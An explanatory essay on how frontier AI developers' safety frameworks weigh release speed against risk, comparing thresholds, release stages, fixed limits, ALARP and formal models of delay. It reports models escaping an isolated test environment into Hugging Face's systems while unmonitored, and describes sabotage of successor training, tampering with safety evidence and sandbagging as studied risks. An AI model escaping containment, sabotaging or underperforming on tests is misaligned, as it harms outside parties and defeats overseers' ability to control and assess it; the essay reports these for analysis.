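# How AI developers' safety policies weigh deployment speed against risk reduction

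## What safety frameworks are and which decisions they govern

A safety framework is a published policy that sets out how an AI developer will decide whether to train, use or release a model that could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework ("frontier" models are the most capable at a given time). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

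In most safety frameworks, the developer describes a level of dangerous ability in advance (a capability threshold), tests new models against it, and commits to particular protections if a model reaches it. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an early UK government account of the idea, also lists readiness to pause development or release if those protections are missing. One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the ability to give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches this threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

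Under a rule of this kind, a developer can release a model without the dangerous ability as soon as testing is finished. The delay is longer when a model has the ability before the protections are ready. OpenAI did not face that situation in its first years. In April 2025 it still judged that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. By September 2026 it had placed an upcoming model, Astra, at the higher of its two thresholds for cyberattack, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. How much delay a given reduction in risk is worth has therefore become a practical question. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the Preparedness Framework as "guiding hard tradeoffs" between building capability and reducing risk.

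The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and developers can rewrite them, although California, New York and the European Union have since created legal duties modeled on them. The frameworks cover only part of what a company means by safety. Anthropic, for instance, addresses everyday misuse in a separate usage policy.

### Which harms count

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a type of ability only if tests can measure the ability and it could plausibly lead to such harm. The harm must also be something nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it did not fit these criteria. The three remaining categories are biological and chemical weapons,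 cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up the research that produces its successors.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) sets no numerical threshold for catastrophic risk. Anthropic uses the term for "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", gives existential threats and the destabilising of global systems as examples, and says it intends the plain meaning of the words. The closest the policy comes to a number is a footnote on novel biological and chemical weapons, which uses an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse as the benchmark.

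The two companies' thresholds also cover different risks. Anthropic's table lists four: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and the automation of research. Cyberattack has no entry of its own, so the ability that put Astra at OpenAI's highest level would not by itself cross any of Anthropic's thresholds. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations in February 2026 without explanation, and guessed that the company thinks such operations are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

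To meet its legal duties, OpenAI keeps a second document with a lower threshold, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would meet that threshold but fall well short of "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ and says its wider safety work deals with many harms below the higher threshold. Even so, when a company reports finding no severe risk in a model, readers need to know which definition it used.

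### Where a framework can slow a model down

A model passes through roughly four stages on its way to the public, and a framework can hold it up at each.

Training is the first stage a framework can govern. Developers train a model in long runs, which now end with a large amount of reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. They can test partly trained copies during a run. OpenAI sets two threshold levels, High and Critical. At High, safeguards against misuse must be ready before release, and security controls must be in place during development. At Critical, the developer also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it ever plans to release the model. A framework can therefore stop a training run. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement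 learning on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold.

The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Staff use the model to write code and run experiments, often with access to sensitive systems. In its policy, Anthropic calls this the most likely setting, in the near term, for sabotage by an AI system, because the model could tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence on their safety. OpenAI applies its framework to AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) even when only its own staff use them, provided they are a substantial advance in capability. Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than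 any it has already analysed in public. That commitment does not require the company to stop using the model in the meantime.

External release, making the model available to people outside the company, can begin with a limited group such as safety testers or vetted customers. Developers often require less strict safeguards for a limited release. Since October 2024, Anthropic's rules have distinguished general access from use by sufficiently trusted people. General access required protections that could survive intensive red-teaming (paid attempts to break them), while access controls and monitoring were enough for trusted users. A limited release gives some users the benefits early while the developer watches what happens.

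General release is the last stage, and the hardest to reverse if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then copy and run the model and the developer cannot recall the copies. OpenAI counts a decision to publish weights, or to let customers retrain a model, as a possible new deployment that needs its own assessment, even if the model is old. Google DeepMind carries out parts of its risk assessment at several points before and after deployment. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it assessed every new frontier model before or at its first external deployment.

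The protections that matter differ by stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) pairs research with sealed-off computing environments. It pairs internal deployment with close monitoring and alignment tests, which check that the model behaves as its makers intend, and external deployment with defences against misuse and misalignment at scale.

### What delay costs and what haste costs

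A developer that has paid to train a model earns nothing from it until release. Anthropic admits that its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The protections also use resources. OpenAI wrote that its stricter security requirements of August 2026 had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

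Delaying a model's release can also deprive the public of its benefits. A model with enough biological knowledge to help a poisoner may also help someone looking for a cure. In cybersecurity the harmful and beneficial uses are even closer, because attackers and defenders both need to find vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. If that is right, each month of delay leaves defenders less time to use the advantage. However, OpenAI has a commercial interest in releasing its models, and the argument supports early access for defenders much better than it supports early access for everyone.

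Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. That research depends on access to the newest models, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in them. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than those that overtake it, which every developer is inclined to believe of itself.

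Haste first causes harm in testing, and every later step depends on the tests. If they understate what a model can do, the model is classified as below the threshold and the safeguards never come into force. Anthropic's original policy required a full round of tests every three months, and the company later concluded that, because of this schedule, its teams had tested often at the expense of testing thoroughly. In a review of that first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company lengthened the interval to six months. Its experience suggests that a strict schedule is not always the cautious choice.

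During an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, models running with reduced safeguards broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model responsible, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed to the company having underestimated the model's abilities. This is evidence of misjudgement more than of hurry, but extra time for testing is supposed to catch such errors.

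Haste can also cause harm that nobody can undo. A developer can end a delay at any time, but it cannot retrieve stolen weights or a weapon design that has already spread. This is the best reason to lean towards caution when the estimates are poor, though it is not decisive, because delay can also cause permanent harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug. The developer bears most of the financial cost of delay itself, within weeks, while a catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders and may never happen. A company that decides case by case, under commercial pressure, will therefore tend to give too much weight to the cost of delay, and a policy written beforehand is one way to correct for that.

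### From 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in 2026. OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its own framework on 18 December. It scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, after allowing for protections. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below, and could continue developing only those that scored high or below.

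On 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third company with a framework. That same month, at an international summit in Seoul, a larger group of developers promised governments that they would publish their own. OpenAI (2025) reported its progress on its Seoul commitments before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Developers have revised their frameworks often since then. Anthropic's second version, of October 2024, replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the thresholds. OpenAI's second version, of 15 April 2025, dropped the low and medium scores and introduced the current two thresholds. Google DeepMind issued new versions in February and September 2025, and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026 and added Risk Reports, which are periodic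 published assessments of the dangers of its models and of whether the benefits justify them. Version 3.4, issued in July, was the company's ninth version in under three years. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework too.

### An imagined release decision

Suppose a developer finishes training a model at the start of March and wants to start selling it on 31 March. The developer's safety framework has four rules, which include more numbers than real frameworks usually do.

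- **Capability threshold:** the model can give someone with an undergraduate degree in biology substantial help in making a known pathogen.
- **Safeguard standard**, the test that protections must pass before release: outside experts spend 300 hours trying to get round the model's filters, and none of them obtains a complete set of instructions.
- **Pacing rule**, which governs how fast release may proceed: for the first two weeks only vetted hospitals and universities have access.
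- **Pre-committed response**, an action announced in advance for a stated event: if anyone finds a general way round the filters, the developer switches off all answers on advanced biology within a day, and leaves them off until the filters pass the test again.

On 10 March, the biology tests show that the model is over the threshold, so the launch date now depends on the filters. Outside experts break them after 40 hours, engineers need three weeks to repair them, and the repaired filters pass a second test on 14 April. Some risk remains ("residual risk" in the framework), because filters that survive 300 hours of expert attack may not survive a million users. The two weeks of limited access are meant to show how large that risk is.

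On 22 April, the eighth day of the two-week limited release, a university researcher finds a prompt that gets past the filters. The developer switches off the biology answers that evening without needing a meeting, because it had already said it would do so. Repairs and a third test last until 6 May. The limited release had six days left when the researcher reported the problem, and the framework has no rule on whether the two weeks now resume or start again. General release would fall on 12 May if they resume or 20 May if they start again, and a competitor has announced its own launch for 15 May.

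## Fixed limits and weighted trade-offs

A fixed limit requires a developer to reach a set level of protection, and so in effect a set level of risk, before it releases a model. For example, its filters might have to withstand 300 hours of expert attack. The developer may launch once it reaches that level, however long that takes. In a weighted trade-off, the developer instead adds the harm it expects from releasing the model to the losses from the time spent making it safer, and chooses the delay that minimizes the total.

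Both rules can be stated exactly using p(t), the probability that the model causes a catastrophe if the developer releases it after t months of work on safeguards.

- Under a fixed limit r, release at the earliest t for which p(t) ≤ r.
- Under a weighted trade-off, release at the t that minimises p(t)·L + c·t, where L is the harm a catastrophe would do and c is the cost of each month of delay.

r is meaningful only if the developer also specifies which harms it covers and over what period. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours, while nuclear regulators measure risk per reactor-year. A twelve-month limit for AI would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The number of hazards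 that share a limit also matters. US regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket-launch hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which allowed about the same total risk. An AI developer that allows 0.1% for biological weapons and another 0.1% for cyberattacks therefore accepts more risk than one that allows 0.1% for all harms combined.

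### A worked example

Suppose each month of safeguard work removes the same share of whatever risk remains. Then p(t) = p0·e^(−kt), where p0 is the risk before any work and k is the speed of the work. Under the weighted rule, the developer should stop when a little more waiting would cost as much as it saves. Waiting costs c a month. It saves k·p(t)·L a month, which is the rate at which the risk is falling multiplied by the harm. Setting the two equal gives

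t* = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·L/c)

and the risk left at that moment is c/(kL). If k·p0·L is no bigger than c to begin with, the developer should release at once.

Suppose p0 = 2% and k = 0.5, so a month's work removes about 39% of the remaining risk. Suppose also that a month of delay does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe does 1,000. Delay then becomes five times as harmful because, say, criminals are attacking hospitals that the model could help defend.

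| Rule | Wait, c = 1 | Risk left | Total cost | Wait, c = 5 | Risk left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | none | 2% | 20 | none | 2% | 20 |
| Weighted trade-off | 4.6 months | 0.2% | 6.6 | 1.4 months | 1% | 16.9 |
| Limit of 0.5% | 2.8 months | 0.5% | 7.8 | 2.8 months | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| Limit of 0.1% | 6.0 months | 0.1% | 7.0 | 6.0 months | 0.1% | 31.0 |

When c rises from 1 to 5, the wait under the weighted rule falls by more than three months and the remaining risk rises fivefold, although the model is no safer than before. Most of the dispute between the two camps is over whether that is sensible or alarming. At c = 1 the choice among the three rules hardly matters, since their totals all fall between 6.6 and 7.8, compared with 20 for releasing at once. At c = 5 the strict limit is worse than doing no safeguard work at all, because six months of waiting at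 that weight bring its total to 31.

The weighted rule also oddly lets a developer that is bad at safety research release sooner, because waiting reduces its risk so little. If safeguard work is slow, with k = 0.05, the developer should release at once, at the full 2% risk. Under the 0.5% limit, slower safeguard work means a longer wait, which in this case is 28 months.

The two rules agree when r = c/(kL), or equivalently L = c/(kr). Anyone who picks a limit therefore also implies a value for L, the harm from a catastrophe, whether they meant to or not. With c = 1, a developer with a 0.5% limit behaves as if a catastrophe were as bad as 400 months of delay. With a 0.1% limit, the figure is 2,000 months. If delay becomes five times as harmful and the limit stays the same, the implied L also rises fivefold, even though nobody has changed their mind about how bad a catastrophe would be.

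A defender of fixed limits can deny that they are implicit trade-offs. Koessler and colleagues point out that criteria for acceptable risk can rest on fairness, rights or consent as well as on utility. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose more than a certain risk on people who never agreed to it is not weighing that risk against benefits, but still has to explain why the limit is 0.5% and not 0.4%.

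### As low as reasonably practicable

Many industries combine a fixed limit with a weighted trade-off. The operator must first bring risk below a ceiling, whatever the cost, and then keep reducing it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The framework originated in Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 and spread to nuclear power, aerospace and shipping. Often there is also a lower threshold, below which the operator doesn't have to reduce risk further. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", so ALARP applies between the two.

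The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from Edwards v. National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about the roof of a coal mine. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes the judgment in its guide *ALARP "at a glance"*. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble of averting it, and may stop only by proving a "gross disproportion" between them. The test is still a trade-off, but it is heavily biased towards safety. HSE's advice on cost-benefit analysis says that an operator must adopt any measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure that costs slightly more than it is worth is still compulsory.

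If "gross" means three to one in the delay model, the developer keeps working until another month's delay would lose three times what it saves, which leaves a risk of c/(3kL). At c = 1, that takes 6.8 months and leaves a risk of 0.07%. At c = 5, it takes 3.6 months and leaves 0.33%. At c = 20, the developer would release at once under the plain weighted rule, and ALARP without a ceiling would allow a risk of 1.3%. With a ceiling of 0.5%, the developer would still have to wait 2.8 months.

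The obvious complaint about ALARP is that it is vague. HSE admits that there is "little guidance from the courts" on what it requires, and other critics blame the rule for excessive caution and for stifling innovation. The rule would be even vaguer for AI. An inspector can find out what it costs to shore up a roof and roughly how often roofs fall, whereas AI developers know some of the costs of their safeguards but can only guess how many catastrophes those safeguards prevent.

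### The case for a limit

The first argument for fixed limits is that outsiders would bear most of the harm of a catastrophe, but under a weighted rule the company picks the values of L and c. If it gives outsiders' losses less weight than its own, the calculation will favour early release even when the arithmetic is right. In the worked example, a developer that counts only a tenth of the harm (L = 100) releases at once, believing it has chosen the best date. Society's expected loss is then 20, when a later release could have reduced it to 6.6.

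The argument is really about who does the weighing. A regulator could set L and c, and a company that chooses its own limit can choose a lax one for the same selfish reasons. Koessler and colleagues would like regulators to define acceptable risk, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives. But while developers still write their own frameworks, a numerical limit is more practical because outsiders can see 0.5% and object to it. A self-serving estimate of the losses from delay is much easier to miss, because it is part of a calculation that few people read.

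A limit also requires fewer estimates than the weighted rule. A developer needs only the current risk to apply a limit, while the weighted rule requires p0, k, L and c, and the developer can nudge each of them. All these estimates are poor because there have been few incidents to learn from, so most come from modelling and expert opinion. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them.

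But the current risk is one of the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and a fixed limit gives the company a reason to distort the estimate. Suppose the true risk is 2% and staff under pressure to launch report 0.4%. Under the 0.5% limit, the company releases the model that day. Under the weighted rule (with c = 1), the same false figure still delays release by 1.4 months, by which time the true risk has fallen to 1%. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent, so that no single person can control the total. They also conclude that, for now, risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to test. Although bad estimates are a modest reason to prefer limits, they are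 mainly a reason not to apply either rule automatically.

A developer can reverse a delay but not every catastrophe, and it will know more about its model next month than it does today. Waiting therefore has a value that the expected loss, p(t)·L, leaves out, because it keeps open the choice of never releasing the model. A calculation based on today's estimates will tend to set the release date too early.

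Someone who weighs trade-offs carefully can reply that the calculation should include the value of keeping options open, and can raise L for harms that nobody can repair. Some regulators similarly give extra weight to severe harms within their fixed limits. The Dutch nuclear rule allows an accident that kills 100 people at most once in ten million years, and one that kills 1,000 at most once in a billion, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. The reply is least convincing for human extinction, because L has no obvious value there and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

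### The case for weighing

Opponents of fixed limits argue that risk is continuous. A model with a 0.51% risk is hardly more dangerous than one with a 0.49% risk, yet a 0.5% limit rules out only the first. It is hard to justify putting the limit at any particular point without comparing the harm with the benefits. Existing limits look arbitrary. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. In a document on nuclear risk, HSE comments that some hazards are "arguably more readily acceptable" than others.

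An arbitrary line can still be useful. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is arbitrary, but it would be hopeless to have each driver work out the best speed for each street. Setting a limit can also involve weighing risks against benefits. Guidance in other industries often says to ignore benefits once a risk is over the limit, but Koessler and colleagues take this to apply only to using a limit, and hold that whoever sets it should always consider the benefits. On this view, a limit records the result of that weighing and works for as long as the inputs stay roughly the same. In the worked example, a 0.1% limit is sensible at c = 1 but a serious mistake at c = 5.

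People also die because of delay, such as patients whom the model would have helped doctors to treat. Their deaths matter as much as deaths from misuse, but a fixed limit does not account for them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) estimates that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes.

That figure cannot go into the sum as it stands, because the cost c is only the difference made by one more month without one particular model. Nearly all of those people would die whether the company released it in March or in April, and rival models may supply many of the same benefits. The remaining benefits are hard to measure. Maritime regulators, who have gone further than most in weighing benefits, used company revenue as a stand-in for them and borrowed an acceptable ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation. Revenue would miss many of the benefits of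 AI, such as basic scientific advances, and it is also the measure developers would most like to use. Still, c is not zero, and a developer that never revisits a limit is treating it as zero.

The last complaint is that a limit alone gives a developer no reason to reduce risk further once it meets the limit. With a 0.5% limit, the developer is allowed to stop at 0.5%, although another week of work would lower the risk to 0.44%, preventing about 0.6 units of expected harm for a quarter of a unit of delay. The problem grows with the number of releases. If a developer releases ten models a year, each exactly at the limit, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is nearly 5%.

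ALARP addresses this by requiring the developer to keep reducing risk below the ceiling until the burden of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The ceiling protects the public from a developer that has convinced itself that delay would be very harmful. On these arguments, the hybrid is better than a fixed limit or a weighted trade-off alone, but it still involves guesswork, because judging what is "grossly disproportionate" means comparing two estimates.

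### Formal models of growth, delay and extinction

Several economists and philosophers have developed versions of the weighted rule for advanced AI as a whole. Their models weigh human extinction against a very large increase in wealth or lifespan, so the results do not apply directly to the release of one product. The models are useful mainly for seeing which assumptions most affect the results.

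In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He describes his risk figures as "completely made up". In his model, running the AI is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the annual risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so that value is about 6. The growth rate divided by the risk is 10, so the society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years of consumption.

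How soon society should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With a logarithmic utility function, where the appeal fades slowly, it should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. With a function that levels off faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), it should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is only 5 and society should not start.

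In a second version of the model, society faces the whole risk at once. With the same coefficient of 2, Jones finds that society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth, and only 7.1% even for infinite consumption, because there is a ceiling on how much anyone can enjoy. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, the cutoff would rise to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. The model leaves out safety research and the option of waiting. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the deaths of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people's instincts differ on this, which could justify lower cutoffs.

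In later work, the same economist puts an explicit price on risk. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk in most of the scenarios he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations. In a January 2025 draft, Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. That is about 13% of GDP for each percentage point of risk, less than a seventh of the price implied by the value of a life. Anyone applying a weighted rule has to choose between figures like these.

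Other models add the option of waiting. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching a superintelligent system against the other risks that build up while humanity waits for a safer one. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to accept. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model from *The AI Dilemma* to let society pause for safety work. In August 2025 Houlden disclosed an error in the code that calculated the best pause, and the corrected version favours pausing under some settings.

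Bostrom analyzes delay in the most detail, and counts only the interests of people already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence, if it went well, would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. If the gain were only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 33%.

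When waiting is possible, his model has the same structure as the worked example, with risk that falls exponentially and a cost of delay that consists of the people who die in the meantime. Write k for the yearly rate at which the risk falls, m0 for the death rate before launch and m1 for the death rate after a successful one. The best time to launch is then

t* = (1/k)·ln(p0·(m0 + k)/(m0 − m1))

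If the risk starts at 20% and safety work halves it every year, the formula gives a wait of 2.6 years and a 3.4% risk at launch. If safety work removes only 10% of the risk a year, the wait shrinks to eight months and the risk at launch is 18.6%. Bostrom notes that very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, and only progress in between justifies a long wait.

In a fuller version, he assumes that safety work speeds up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows as they run out of easier problems. For many settings, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Another version assumes that nobody knows the true risk and that the developer tests the system repeatedly, with the chance of failing each test equal to the system's current risk. No single launch date is best in that case, because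 the developer should launch early if the tests go well and wait if they go badly. This is much the same as applying a limit to the estimated risk.

The 97% figure depends on leaving out future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Bostrom acknowledges this, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he adds that he had planned another analysis that would count them, but that it might never get done. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationist position he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

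The acceptable chance of extinction in these models ranges from zero to anything short of certainty (Jones's result for infinite consumption with logarithmic utility). Much of that range comes from value judgements about future people, long lives and great wealth, so a developer cannot derive its limit directly from the models. The idea of pausing briefly once the system is finished applies more easily to ordinary releases, but it depends on safety work progressing fastest at that stage, which Bostrom assumes but does not demonstrate.

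### How real frameworks word the objective

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic puts a number on r, L or c, so classifying their rules depends on the wording. The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 sets a fixed limit without a figure. Its test for release is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, regardless of the model's benefits. The phrase is slightly inconsistent, because minimising a risk means making it as small as possible, which resembles ALARP, while "sufficiently" lets the developer stop earlier. The limit is clearer at the Critical threshold, where OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough, whatever the cost of delay.

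The 16 companies that made commitments in Seoul in 2024 also chose limits, promising to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Google's 2018 AI principles, which Koessler and colleagues quote, set a weighted rule. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed "that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". The word "substantially" adds a margin for safety, much as "grossly" does in the British rule.

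Anthropic has moved from a fixed limit to a weighted trade-off. Until February 2026, it was committed to bringing the absolute risk of its models down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Version 3.4 of its policy states the aim, from the perspective of the world at large, as making sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs".

A test of whether benefits exceed costs is weaker than the weighted trade-off because it compares releasing a model with never releasing it, and leaves out later release. A developer can therefore pass the test and still release much too early. Suppose the model in the worked example is worth 50 units to the world. Releasing it at once, with an expected harm of 20, passes the test with a net benefit of 30 units, but waiting 4.6 months would give a net benefit of about 43. Jones's cutoffs and Bostrom's 97% have the same weakness.

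Anthropic's policy still sets limits in two places. The first is its recommendations for the whole industry, which describe how to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", although Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. The second is a firmer promise that applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In that case, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk "is contained", and will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

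## Capability thresholds

Safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds because developers cannot yet reliably estimate risk, which both a fixed limit and a weighted trade-off require. The chance of a biological attack, for example, depends partly on whether the attackers can get the materials and whether the police notice them. A developer cannot test either of these, but it can test its model's knowledge of virology.

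Thresholds of this kind also separate a model's capabilities from the quality of its safeguards. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to check its safeguards by repeating its tests for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards on. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls that method "totally inadequate". A safeguarded model usually refuses when a tester asks directly, so it would look safe even if a determined user could get around the refusals. OpenAI now tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, and assesses the safeguards separately.

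The drawback of capability thresholds is that they don't account for who has access to a model, which can make the same ability nearly harmless or very dangerous. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is a small risk if only 500 vetted virologists can use it and a much larger one if 500 million people can, yet it crosses the threshold in both cases.

Anthropic partly avoids this problem because one of its thresholds takes into account how people use a model. Its sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act independently and deceive. Anthropic could therefore cross it by giving an old model new permissions.

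A developer also has to decide what to compare the model with. OpenAI measures help with known weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic measures help with new weapons against a hypothetical world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Without a fixed date, developers could end up comparing each model only with its predecessor and miss a large total increase in risk. For example, if each of ten successive models raised a novice's chance of making a weapon by three percentage points, each increase would be small, but the total would be 30 points.

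### The thresholds in force

A model at OpenAI's High level significantly increases an existing danger, and one at its Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind. Anthropic has only one level for each of its four thresholds. The table compares OpenAI's version of April 2025 with Anthropic's of July 2026.

| Area | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known weapon | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological agent from start to finish without human help | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training. New weapons: replaces scarce, world-leading expertise |
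| Cyberattack | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | No threshold |
| AI research | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Could replace the company's whole research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
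| Sabotage by the model | No threshold | No threshold | Has the access, independence and capacity for deceit to make a later catastrophe more likely |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology thresholds cover different people. OpenAI's highest level, Critical, covers an expert who uses the model to create something comparable to the most dangerous agents on the US government's list, which includes smallpox and anthrax. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but without any of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design a new weapon. Anthropic reworded this threshold in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. A model that ran a laboratory by itself and produced a known, regulated pathogen would reach OpenAI's Critical level but would not cross Anthropic's threshold, because the weapon would not be new.

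Some thresholds are worded too loosely to settle a disagreement about whether a model has reached them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High level for biology could mean that the model enables 0.01% of novices to make a weapon, or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, that would be the difference between one success and 10,000. The review also raises the concern that the High level for cyberattack depends on automation, when a model could make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work.

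The reviewer thought the Critical level for cyberattack "sounds extremely high". OpenAI says it first released a model it treated as High in this category in February 2026, and that it placed Astra at Critical on 1 September. The High level therefore gave less than seven months' warning of the Critical level.

Capability thresholds are also more likely to cover dangers that a company can test for, so a substantial danger can lack a threshold because it is hard to measure. OpenAI removed nuclear weapons from its main categories in 2025, partly because building a bomb still requires fissile material and partly because nobody can study the subject fully without classified information. It now lists them as a "research category", which has no High or Critical level. Other research categories include undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests).

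Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In September 2025, it sharpened their definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and said that it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). The same update added a critical level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does include manipulation in the risk tiers of the separate framework it keeps for its legal duties. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

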